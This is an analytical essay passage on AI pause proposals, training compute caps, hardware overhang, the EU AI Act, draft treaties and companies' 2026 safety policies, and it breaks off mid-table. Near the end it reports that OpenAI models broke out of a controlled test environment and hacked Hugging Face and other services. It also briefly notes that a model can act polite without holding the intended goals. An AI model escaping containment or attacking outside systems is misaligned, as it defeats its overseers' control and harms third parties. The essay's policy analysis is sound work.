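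Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, expects the company to lose no revenue, because enough other customers are waiting for the same chips. If she is right, developers in the United States and elsewhere will train on the chips that Chinese companies can no longer rent, and the world will do about as much training as before.

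## The 2023 call to pause large training runs: would progress jump when a pause ends?

In March 2023, five months after the first broad US controls on AI chips, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on all AI developers to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, its most capable model at the time, a week earlier. The letter asked for a public and verifiable pause that covered every important developer, and for governments to impose a moratorium if companies did not agree to one quickly. More than 31,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

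No pause followed. Musk founded a new AI company, xAI, that same year, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

Critics objected to the letter for different reasons. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and said his company was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time. If so, a six-month pause might hardly have affected OpenAI. Timnit Gebru and other AI ethicists thought the letter drew attention away from harms that AI was already causing, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, wanted an indefinite pause. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, raised the leakage objection, opposing a pause because it would "simply benefit China" (Prakash, 2023, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn't support a 6-month A.I. pause*).

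In reply to this objection, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) argues that six months is too short for anyone else to catch up. That is plausible, but the institute admitted on the same page that the safety rules it hoped to see would take longer than six months to put in place. A pause long enough to put them in place would also give other countries more time to catch up.

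For *Why They're Worried*, a student paper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories of the letter, got replies from 37 and interviewed 21 of them. Almost none had signed with much hope that developers would stop. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist, said the companies feared a winner-take-all contest and did not trust each other to pause. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, hoped the letter would give cautious companies some cover and thought they had slowed down, though he admitted that nobody could know. The sample is small and includes only people who signed, but if even they did not expect a pause, developers had no reason to hurry before it. The letter therefore does not test the haste objection.

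### How an overhang would build up

The letter also revived the worry that progress would jump when a pause ends. Suppose a government caps the size of training runs for a few years. Developers keep training models up to the cap. Meanwhile, chip designers bring out better chips, and companies buy more of them to run the models they already have. When the government lifts the cap, a developer can put much of this extra compute, called the hardware overhang, into a single run and skip several increases in scale that it would otherwise have made one at a time.

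The worry is that a jump would give researchers, governments and the public less time to study each generation of models before the next one arrives. AI would still be at most as advanced after the jump as it would have been without the pause.

The overhang objection, that progress would jump when a pause ends, resembles the green paradox, except that the rush comes after the limit instead of before it. Both objections assume that a limit mostly moves an activity to another time. The green paradox depends on owners who look ahead, but an overhang can build up without anyone planning for it, as long as chips accumulate. Unlike the green paradox, the overhang objection also requires the limit to end.

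In *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), written for the research group AI Impacts, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that progress would jump only if governments lifted the limit suddenly or developers found a way around it, and if developers could then catch up. In one simple model, they return at once to the path they would have followed without a pause. In another, they resume at the old rate, so a two-year pause delays everything by two years. Stein-Perlman thought the truth was somewhere in between. A paused developer misses what it would have learned from each run about doing a larger one, as well as the money, talent and research tools that newer models bring in.

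### Belrose's case against a pause

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued later in 2023 that a pause would probably make AI more dangerous. Her ideal pause was a treaty signed by every country able to build powerful AI, but she thought some would refuse to sign or would cheat because they stand to gain so much from AI. She therefore expected a pause in only the United States and some allies, while other countries carried on.

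Her argument about overhang starts from the fact that most proposals limit training but not chip research. The amount of computation a dollar could buy doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, chips would offer 16 times as much per dollar after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty years. If the pause ended suddenly, developers could use all of that increase for training. Lifting it gradually would help, but she doubted that governments would manage this well, and the compute developers could legally use would still grow faster than it would have without a pause.

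She also thought that safety research would stall without new models to study. She argued that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, researchers had spent years on theories that turned out to be of little use. If she is right, a pause would stop the most productive kind of research and give researchers time they cannot use well.

Advocates of regulation replied that Belrose was attacking a proposal nobody had made. They wanted a temporary stop while governments built lasting rules, with no sudden return to unlimited training. She answered that they could not assume lasting rules would follow. Both points are fair, since an overhang matters only if the pause ends abruptly, and governments do abandon restrictions, as some have with their limits on fossil fuel production. Other critics doubted that the well-behaved models of 2023 showed real progress on safety, since a model can learn to act politely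 without adopting the goals its developers want.

By her numbers, the six-month pause the letter proposed also looks fairly harmless, because the same rate of improvement would raise the computation a dollar buys by only about 15 percent in that time.

### What piles up and what does not

Better chips are only part of the growth in training compute. Epoch AI estimates that the compute in the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year. Its figures allow a rough split into three parts:

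- Spending on compute grows about 2.2 times a year, judging by OpenAI, which spent roughly $6 billion in mid-2024 and $13 billion a year later.
- Each dollar buys about 1.3 times as much calculation every year, an Epoch AI estimate that Peter Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, uses.
- The remaining factor, about 1.75, comes from developers devoting more of their compute to the largest run or letting it run longer.

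A pause would affect these parts differently. Chip designs would keep improving, though perhaps more slowly if AI developers bought fewer chips. Data centres are built only if someone pays for them years in advance. The share of compute that goes into one run does not accumulate, but a developer can raise it as soon as the pause ends, up to nearly all of the company's compute.

The table shows how the overhang after a two-year pause depends on spending. The pause keeps the largest run at its present size, when it would otherwise grow 25-fold. The calculation assumes that chips keep improving at 1.3 times a year and that, when the pause ends, the developer can devote the same share of its compute to one run as it could have without the pause. The last column converts the overhang into years of ordinary fivefold growth.

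| Spending on compute during the pause | Developer's total compute at the end | Largest possible run at the end | Years of growth available at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 2.2 times a year, as before | 8.2 times | 25 times | 2.0 |
| Grows 1.5 times a year | 3.8 times | 12 times | 1.5 |
| Stays level | 1.7 times | 5 times | 1.0 |

Better chips account for a factor of only 1.7 in every row. The developer's ability to put a larger share of its compute into one run accounts for a factor of about 3. This is the least certain part of the calculation, because a company that has used most of its chips to serve customers for two years cannot easily reassign them. If that share did not rise at all, the overhang would equal four to sixteen months of growth.

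The most realistic row depends on how long data centres take to build. Epoch AI estimates one to two years for a data centre costing about $3 billion, two to three years for one costing $10 billion to $30 billion, and four to five years for a new chip factory. Sites already under construction when a pause began would probably open anyway, so a short pause could come close to the top row. In a longer pause, companies would have a reason to order fewer buildings, because they might never be allowed to do the training runs they were planning, much as the disinvestment effect gives oil companies a reason to cut back. But people would go on using existing models, so companies would keep building data centres to run them. Something like the middle row therefore seems most likely, although nobody has observed a pause of this length.

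One much higher forecast is that a developer could train with 32,000 times as much effective compute after a three-year pause, because every year chips and algorithms would each improve fourfold and spending would double. If chips instead improve 1.3 times a year and algorithms threefold, the same calculation gives about 475 times as much. Even that figure includes better algorithms, many of which developers could have used during the pause.

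### A harmful pause or a less useful one?

Many arguments about overhang fail to distinguish a pause that does harm from one that helps less than its supporters hope. Suppose the dangerous models are the ones that need 125 times today's compute, which developers would reach in three years at the usual rate. In the middle row of the table, developers resume after a two-year pause at 12 times today's compute and need about another year and a half to reach 125. The pause therefore delays the dangerous models by about six months, which is a poor result for a two-year pause but still a delay. In the bottom row the delay is a year, and in the top row there is none.

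To show that a pause is worse than no pause, a critic has to argue that losing the intermediate models does more harm than the extra time does good. A pause means safety researchers spend two years studying the models they already had instead of gradually better ones. That loss could outweigh the benefit of a six-month delay if most of what matters comes from studying the strongest models. It would not if researchers can learn plenty from existing models, or if governments use the time to write good rules.

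The speed of the catch-up matters too. A training run takes weeks or months, and a developer that jumps straight to one 12 times larger than any it has done before will probably have failures to fix. If closing the gap takes a year, researchers get back much of the time with intermediate models that the pause seemed to take from them. The jump is therefore harmful only if developers use up a large overhang within months, and only if they would not have built the dangerous models during the two years without a pause. If they would have, the pause postpones those models.

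These conditions could all hold at once, but a critic has to argue for each of them. A pause directly delays progress, and a critic needs good evidence to show that a side effect of the delay is larger than the delay itself.

### Looking for overhangs in history

In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technological progress, mostly of costs and production. He looked for a steady trend that stopped for an outside reason, such as a war or a law, and then caught up quickly. An important input also had to have kept improving during the stop. He found no good example.

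The closest example of such a jump was the land speed record, which stopped rising in 1939 because of the Second World War and then barely moved until 1963. During those years engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Once someone put one in a car, the record climbed very fast for two years, but it did not quite reach the old trend and soon stalled again. Few people cared much about the record, and a more valuable technology might have adopted a similar advance sooner.

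Other cases fit less well. Progress in optical cables paused and then caught up completely, but the pause came from a technical problem that engineers had to solve. The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, and Americans drank less after the ban than before it. Supporters of nuclear power hope that looser regulation would bring construction costs back to the level of the 1960s, but they do not expect costs to fall to where the 1960s trend would have led by now.

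Heninger suggested several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. American scientists halted some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 and resumed them under stricter rules after the 1975 Asilomar conference, which the Future of Life Institute also cites as proof that a pause can work. Bans also scare away investors and students, not all of whom return, and they reduce demand for the input that is supposed to pile up. He concluded that AI progress would more likely resume at the old rate or a slower one, though an overhang remained plausible.

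The search covered several hundred graphs, but it is weaker evidence than that number suggests. Heninger did not count how many of the technologies went through a pause that was imposed from outside and later ended, and there were probably few. AI also differs from most of them in a way that makes an overhang more likely, because a developer can turn money and chips into a larger training run within months.

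Critics cited warships as a counterexample. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 almost stopped battleship building until it lapsed in 1936. The US Navy entered the Second World War with eight aircraft carriers and built about 140 more by 1945. Aircraft had improved greatly in the meantime, so the new carriers were far more powerful than earlier ones.

Heninger examined the case and was not convinced. The best available figures showed something like an overhang for the American navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not for the other great powers, and they contained errors as large as a factor of ten. He also argued that the size of a navy depends mostly on the international situation. The timing supports him, because the great American expansion came with the war and not when the treaty ended. But countries tend to abandon arms treaties when they fear each other, so a pause on AI could end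 just as governments were ready to spend almost anything, a danger that the cost data would not show. Italy also understated the weight of its ships while the treaty was in force, and Japan eventually withdrew.

### Would researchers improve algorithms instead?

A cap on training compute does not stop people from finding algorithms that achieve the same result with less compute. Estimates in *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, range from a threefold to a sixtyfold reduction a year in the compute needed. At the threefold rate, after two years a model trained at the cap would match one that would have needed nine times as much compute at the start, so the cap would slow progress but not stop it.

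Developing algorithms also takes compute, because researchers have to test them. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours strict limits on AI, listed 36 innovations behind two leading open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute the published experiments for each had used. He estimated that about half could still have been developed even if each project had been limited to the compute that trained GPT-2, a 2019 model, or to eight H100 chips. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no calculation, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, although testing some of them took many chips.

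He concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls are unlikely to slow it much in rival countries. The estimate leaves out failed experiments and much of the later work of testing ideas in large models, so a cap would slow progress more than it implies. The compute used to develop new innovations was also growing about 2.5 times a year. On that trend, the typical innovation of 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, and a cap at that level could matter. But researchers with less compute would use it more carefully and might look for methods that suit small models.

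Research on the effect of scale supports the view that caps would slow progress. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), many improvements help mainly in large training runs. Frontier developers have become tens of thousands of times more efficient, while small developers have gained much less. Some of the best ideas also look unimpressive in small tests, so researchers who can't run large ones may overlook them.

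*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) puts this into an extreme but simple model. Let

- T be the compute used for training, and
- A be the quality of the algorithms.

Capability is A × T, up to a maximum of T². With T at 100, raising A from 20 to 100 increases capability from 2,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 500 adds nothing.

In the model, if researchers do reach 500 while T stays at 100, the extra quality goes unused during the pause. When the pause ends and T rises fivefold to 500, capability rises to 250,000, 25 times its level during the pause. Better algorithms would then add to the overhang, just as better chips do. This happens only if researchers can find those algorithms without large runs to test them on, which the evidence on scale makes doubtful. They may instead turn to methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do.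 Those methods would not add to the overhang, because developers could use them at once.

But they would weaken the cap. *The Closing Window* points out that governments would have to keep lowering the threshold as dangerous models needed less compute, and that the limit would probably fail if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train one. A threshold that everyone expects to fall each year is a limit that tightens over time, which by Sinn's rule gives people a reason to hurry.

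## Limits with a start date: the EU AI Act and proposed caps on training

The 2023 letter gave developers no date to beat, because no government adopted it. The European Union's AI Act, which became law on 1 August 2024, set one. Its rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their products, took effect a year later. The Act makes companies document, test and secure the models they offer in Europe but does not limit how much anyone trains, so it works more like a small tax than a cap. Still, its published start date, its compute threshold and its easier deadline for models released early could each lead developers to change their plans.

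### The dates and the thresholds

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act becomes law |
| 18 July 2025 | The European Commission publishes guidelines on which models the rules cover |
| 2 August 2025 | The rules apply to new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can fine companies that break the rules |
| 2 August 2027 | General-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 have to comply |

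The thresholds are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model that generates text, speech, images or video normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP. Its provider must keep technical records, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

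The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is among the most capable and could cause harm across Europe. The provider must tell the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross this line. It must also test the model for serious risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A provider can argue that its model does not belong in this group, and the Commission can add a model to the group even if it falls below the line.

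Under *Article 111* of the EU AI Act, models on the market before 2 August 2025 have two extra years to comply. The EU kept this deadline when it amended the Act in 2026. *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*, an analysis by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, calls the extension sensible because compliance takes a lot of time and effort. It notes that a modified model also gets the extra time if both it and the original were on the market before that date.

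The Act is more lenient towards older high-risk systems, such as those that decide who gets into a school. Most are exempt until their makers significantly change the design. The exemption originally covered systems released before 2 August 2026, but the amendment moved the cut-off to the date the rules for these systems start to apply, which the EU has postponed. A company that had rushed to release a system before the original date would have done so unnecessarily.

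### Did developers change their plans?

Developers had little time to train a model specifically to beat the deadline of 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) came out only 15 days earlier, and a large training run takes months, so a company could at most have brought forward the release of a nearly finished model. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, five days after the deadline. If the two extra years to comply had been worth much to OpenAI, it would probably have tried to launch a week sooner. But one release is not enough to conclude that nobody hurried. That would take a comparison of many companies' release dates with their usual pace, and competition was already pushing them to release models quickly.

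The extra time probably did little to help a large developer. A company that plans to sell another model after the cut-off needs compliance staff and procedures anyway, so the extension saves only the work on the older model. The lack of fines in the first year also made missing the date less serious.

A developer could also avoid the stricter rules by keeping a model just below 10²⁵ FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission, warns that thresholds push developers towards methods that use less compute and designs that obey the letter of the rule but defeat its purpose. This describes an incentive, not observed behaviour. The study also recommends raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP because the current one covers too many models, which suggests that many developers crossed it.

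Some strong models were trained with compute well below the threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty, estimates about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B. Both are half the threshold or less, while a developer who wanted the best model that escapes the rules would stop just short of it. DeepSeek had another reason to economise on compute, because American export controls limited its supply of chips.

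The remaining way to avoid the rules is to keep a model out of Europe. The duties begin when a company first makes a model available there, wherever it trained the model. Withholding it would leave Europeans without it but would not reduce training anywhere. Release dates alone can't show whether a company withheld a model because of the Act, since European privacy and competition law also delay products.

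### Why computing time is not like oil

Suppose governments went further and announced that, from a certain date, nobody may do a training run above some size. Sinn's argument does not carry over directly to this cap. An oil owner can keep a barrel for next year, but an hour of computing that a developer doesn't use today is lost. Developers therefore earn no resource rent by holding hours back, and they already have every reason to use each one for whatever pays best now, so they have no saved stock that an announcement could make them release.

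Companies can stockpile chips, as Chinese companies did with memory before the American controls of December 2024, but Scher and colleagues put the life cycle of chips at "only a few years". A dollar also buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year as it did the year before, so a chip stored for two years is worth about 59 percent of its original price, even if it works perfectly. A training cap restricts how people use chips, not whether they can buy them, so owners have little reason to store chips unless they expect the cap to end and leave a hardware overhang to exploit.

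A cap can still make developers hurry in one way. They sometimes postpone a large run because better algorithms and chips will produce a better model for the same money next year. If next year's run will be illegal, they may train now instead. But they need chips for the run, and a large data centre takes a year or more to build. If the cap takes effect sooner than that, they can only use spare chips or take chips from customers and experiments.

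### One developer's decision

The following figures are invented. A government announces a cap that will start in 12 months. A developer needs two months to prepare a large training run and four months to complete it. The run costs $500 million, of which $400 million is revenue lost because the chips are not serving customers. The new model would earn an extra $50 million a month for two years. If the developer waited a year, better methods would raise that to $70 million a month. Interest is 9 percent a year.

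| Rule | Profit if the developer trains now | Profit if it waits a year |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | $700 million | $1,080 million |
| Cap, but companies may keep selling models trained earlier | $700 million | None, because the run is illegal |
| Cap, and companies must withdraw larger models when it starts | Loss of $200 million | None, because the run is illegal |

Without a cap, the developer waits. If the cap lets it keep selling older models, it trains now, so the announcement causes a rush. If it must withdraw the model when the cap starts, it can sell the model for only six months and earns $300 million, which does not cover the cost. The rule on existing models determines whether the developer hurries, just as the exemption for existing wells does in oil.

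The effect also depends on the length of notice. If companies may keep selling older models, the developer rushes this run only when it has between six and 18 months' notice. With less, it cannot finish the run before the cap. With 18 months or more, it can wait a year as planned and still finish, although a later run would then face the same problem. If companies must withdraw older models, training now is profitable only with more than 16 months' notice, which allows at least ten months of sales.

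The model from the rushed run is also weaker than the one the developer would have trained a year later. If the danger comes mainly from the most capable models, the cap causes a weak green paradox but not a strong one. The example also assumes that the developer would have waited without the cap, but a company in a close race might not have.

The announcement also affects whether companies build new data centres. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a cluster of chips costs $1 billion and earns $300 million a year for five years. At 9 percent interest, those earnings are worth about $1.17 billion today, so the cluster is worth building. If a cap leaves it idle after two years, the earnings are worth only $528 million, and it is not. The cluster could instead run existing models for customers after the cap, but to be worth building it would need to earn at least $222 million in each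 of the last three years, about three quarters of its earlier income.

In this example, 55 percent of the cluster's value comes after the second year. Kellogg's formula gives a share of 71 percent for an ordinary oil well and 41 percent for a shale well. An expected cap should therefore discourage building roughly as much as a ban on oil production two years away would discourage drilling. A developer can speed up training and cut investment at the same time, by putting the chips it has into a large run and cancelling its orders for new ones.

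### Replacing one kind of training with another

Developers can also try to reach the same capability without breaking the cap. This is leakage between methods, whereas oil production shifts between producers or years. Developers first train a model on large amounts of data (pre-training) and then improve it (post-training), for example by rewarding good answers. They can also let the finished model compute for longer on each question, which takes extra compute when the model is used but none in training.

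Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that leading companies were already moving from larger pre-training runs to longer reasoning at the time of use, partly because good text might run short. He cited an estimate that the world has about 300 trillion tokens (small pieces of words) of text, while leading models seemed to use around 15 trillion. He warned that a threshold based on training compute could miss an important source of progress. His essay was a working draft, and other researchers disputed that pre-training had stalled. But companies made this move without any cap, and a cap would give them another reason to continue.

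Post-training can improve a model a lot with little compute. Erben and colleagues cite a small model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) whose score on a standard maths test rose from 45 to 68 percent after extra training that used about 2 percent of the original compute. DeepSeek used about 20 percent of R1's training compute for post-training, which greatly improved its reasoning. Small models still seem to lack the flexible reasoning that larger ones show across subjects, so post-training does not fully replace pre-training. Results on single tests also do not give a leakage rate for capability as a whole.

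Another option is to copy a stronger model by training a weaker one on its answers, a technique called distillation. Erben and colleagues propose to count the compute that the stronger model uses to produce those answers, but not the compute that trained it or the compute used to generate a standard dataset that anyone could reuse. A developer with access to a strong model from before the cap could therefore reproduce much of its ability with little compute counting toward the cap. Copying mostly helps weaker developers catch up, though, so a cap could still slow progress at the frontier.

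Their general rule is to count all compute that directly changes the final model's parameters, including compute used to produce training material for that model. This covers most kinds of training but leaves out compute used to run the model. A developer has to pay for that compute again with every question, so the capability it provides is available only to those who can afford it, which may include a government or a wealthy criminal group.

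The AI Act has a similar gap for companies that modify other companies' models. A company becomes the provider of a modified model only if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. Erben and colleagues put the pre-training compute for Meta's largest Llama 3 model at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Another company could therefore use about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to modify it, more than the threshold for the strictest duties, without becoming its provider. The Commission set the limit high so that ordinary adaptations would not bring new duties, and it can still designate a risky model itself.

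### Notice and non-members in draft treaties

Several researchers have drafted treaties that would impose a real cap. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a worldwide ban on developing AI systems above an agreed amount of compute, an international agency to enforce it, and plans for emergencies. Scher and colleagues, who work on governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote a much more detailed proposal. It would have the United States and China lead a coalition to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until researchers can show that it is safe, which could take decades.

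| Training compute (FLOP) | EU AI Act | Scher and colleagues' draft |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ | Strictest duties | Ban |
| 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ | Ordinary duties | Ban |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ | Ordinary duties | Approval and monitoring, and a ban on this much further training of older models |
| 10²² to 10²³ | Usually none | Approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² | Usually none | None |

People could keep using older models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of them were open-weight, so governments could not stop people from running them. In the developer's decision above, letting people keep using older models rewards a company for rushing to train before the treaty takes effect. The limit on further training reduces that reward, because the company could not improve its last big model much afterward.

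Such a low cap makes the notice period very important. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. At the same speed per chip, a developer with 100,000 H100s would reach that total in under three hours. In 120 days it could reach about 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the limit. Real runs lose time to failures, but even a few weeks' notice would allow very large runs.

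The draft gives members 120 days after the treaty takes effect to find their large clusters and register them. A run above the limit during that time would already be a violation, but inspectors would not yet know where all the chips were. Treaties also often take effect long after governments sign them. The START treaty on nuclear weapons, which the draft cites as a precedent, was signed in 1991 and took effect in 1994. Governments that wanted to prevent a rush would have to stop large runs on the day they signed.

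Later changes could take effect much faster. If waiting would be dangerous, the head of the treaty's technical body could change the threshold immediately for 30 days. After that, the change would need the agreement of both the United States and China. Like the American chip controls imposed without notice, this would prevent a rush before each change unless developers saw it coming. The draft also allows yearly chip production to be capped at a level that replaces old chips and permits slight expansion. The caps are meant to stop a country from building up chips and then leaving the treaty, and would also reduce any hardware overhang.

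Scher and colleagues guess that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would gain perhaps a couple of years. To limit this leakage, their draft would normally bar sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to non-members. Non-members could still rent chips in member countries, where inspectors would monitor them, and countries that joined could own chips under supervision.

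These rules have a better chance of working for chips than for oil because few companies can make advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them, and two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory. If the coalition controlled all these companies, outsiders' supply elasticity would be close to zero, and so would leakage through new production. Smuggling and chips already in other countries would remain problems.

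If trade restrictions and sanctions failed, the draft would allow members to sabotage or attack data centres as a last resort. A coalition that limits oil production can tolerate some leakage, because each barrel left in the ground still helps. Scher and colleagues believe that a single superintelligence built by anyone could kill everyone, so they ultimately cannot accept any leakage. Their plan is therefore more dangerous to enforce, and hard to justify for someone who thinks the risk is much smaller.

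The draft would also restrict research on better algorithms and limit monitored runs to approved methods. These rules would block some ways of getting around a compute cap, but they would also seriously hinder science. Scher and colleagues say the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist, and warn that the treaty would work less well if progress came to depend less on large training runs.

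### When would two rival states both pause?

Critics of such treaties often say that no state would stop while its rival might continue. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others do, to show when this is false. In their model, a leading state and a lagging state each choose once between racing to build superintelligence and pausing. Let

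- P be the leader's chance of winning if both states make the same choice,
- W be the winner's advantage, from 0 (none) to 1 (the loser gets nothing),
- C be the cost to each state of losing control of the AI, where the benefit of winning safely is 1,
- s be the chance that an AI built by a racing state stays under control, which they set at 0.85, and
- B be the advantage in speed from racing, which is (1 − s) divided by a measure of uncertainty about the technology.

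P depends on the leader's lead. With no lead it is 50 percent, and it rises faster with the lead when the technology is less uncertain. If the leader pauses, the lagging state also prefers to pause when

C ≥ W × (1 − e^(−B)) × P / (1 − s) − 1

For the leader, 1 − P takes the place of P. If the rival races instead, pausing is worthwhile only at a higher cost, which for the leader is

C ≥ s × W × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) / (1 − s) − 1

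For the lagging state, the formula has P in place of 1 − P. The table gives the values of C from these formulas when W is 1 and uncertainty is 0.1, which makes B equal to 1.5.

| Leader's lead | Leader's chance of winning (P) | Both race | Each does what it expects the other to do | Leader pauses, rival races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
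| 0.1 | 73% | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 88% | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

If the states are level and both think losing control would be only as bad as winning would be good (C = 1), they race. If they think it would be three times as bad (C = 3), they can settle on a pause, but only if each trusts the other to pause too. When C is above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. Greater uncertainty makes a pause easier, because racing is less likely to decide who wins. If uncertainty doubles to 0.2, level states can agree to pause when C reaches about 0.8, and each pauses whatever the other does when C reaches about 2.2.

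Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the cost of losing control as high, citing polls, open letters and the creation of AI safety institutes since 2023. This evidence shows growing concern, but C is a ratio, and governments may also have come to expect more from winning. Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and they published the paper in May 2026 without peer review.

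The results also depend on two assumptions that favor a pause. In the model, states that pause still compete to build superintelligence, but the winner is certain to control it. A real pause would not guarantee this, so it would be less attractive. The model also sets the risk of losing control in a race at 15 percent, a figure based on expert surveys that Roussel and colleagues admit are uncertain. At 5 percent, evenly matched states would need to put the cost at 2.9 instead of 1.6 before they could agree to pause.

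The model has no notice period because the states choose only once, but it can help explain why one could matter. Suppose both states put the cost at 3 and neither is ahead, so they can agree to pause. If one state builds a lead of 0.2 in the months before the treaty starts, the other will race while the leader pauses. But if both put the cost at 5, the same lead makes the pause more secure, because the leader will pause whatever its rival does and the rival will follow.

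## The pauses of 2026: did rivals fill the gap?

Each state in Roussel and colleagues' model has to guess whether its rival will stop. Companies have the same problem. Since 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had promised to pause training and release unilaterally if it could not make its models safe enough. It responded to the problem by withdrawing that promise in the third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February.

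Anthropic's main reason in the policy is the leakage objection. It argues that if one developer stops while others carry on with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that stopped can no longer do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", according to Futurism. But this was a forecast, and Anthropic wrote in the same policy that the situation had not yet arisen and that it wanted to be ready if it did.

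### Why Anthropic gave up the pledge

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added some practical reasons:

- The danger thresholds were blurrier than it had expected. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high. Laboratory trials take so long that stronger models are out before they finish.
- Governments had moved slowly and cared more about competitiveness.
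- One company may be unable to build the strictest safeguards. The research institute RAND says that its highest standard for protecting models from theft is "currently not possible".

Williams and Freund give a more awkward reason in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could force Anthropic into a very expensive pause, so the company had a motive not to declare it.

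The old promise had always had an escape clause. In the 2024 version, it let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection, provided Anthropic admitted the risk and pressed the US government to regulate. That clause applied after leakage had started, whereas the new policy is based on the assumption that leakage will happen. Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic is now willing to cross a threshold first.

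Anthropic will still delay in two situations. If it clearly leads, it will hold back a model until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses the lead. If all its serious rivals have strong safety measures, it will hold back a model until its own measures match theirs. Both promises cover only models that could automate or greatly speed up the work of large research teams, a threshold that Williams and Freund call very high. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July, and the July version still has the appendix on competitors.

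Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, credits Anthropic for admitting the change before it had to break the promise, but he still thinks it broke a promise that people had relied on. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka also thought the old policy was unworkable and was glad to see it go, but he wanted Anthropic held to account for making it.

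Mowshowitz also argues that when a company announces that nobody can risk stopping alone, others become less willing to stop, so repeating the leakage objection may help make it true. There is some evidence that restraint spreads too. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that eventually followed. But a written policy is much easier to copy than a pause, so this is only weak evidence that rivals would have copied a pause.

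Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but warmed to it on a closer reading. They prefer an honest policy to a pledge the company would not have kept. However, they worry that other developers will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and they seem right to say that a company which blames collective action should be pushing harder for regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down without regulators.

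### OpenAI stops anyway

Five months later, OpenAI did slow down without regulators. In July, its models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, its next flagship model, might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives these two developments as the company's reasons for strengthening its safeguards.

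Most of the holds concerned reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

| When | Who | What it held back | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
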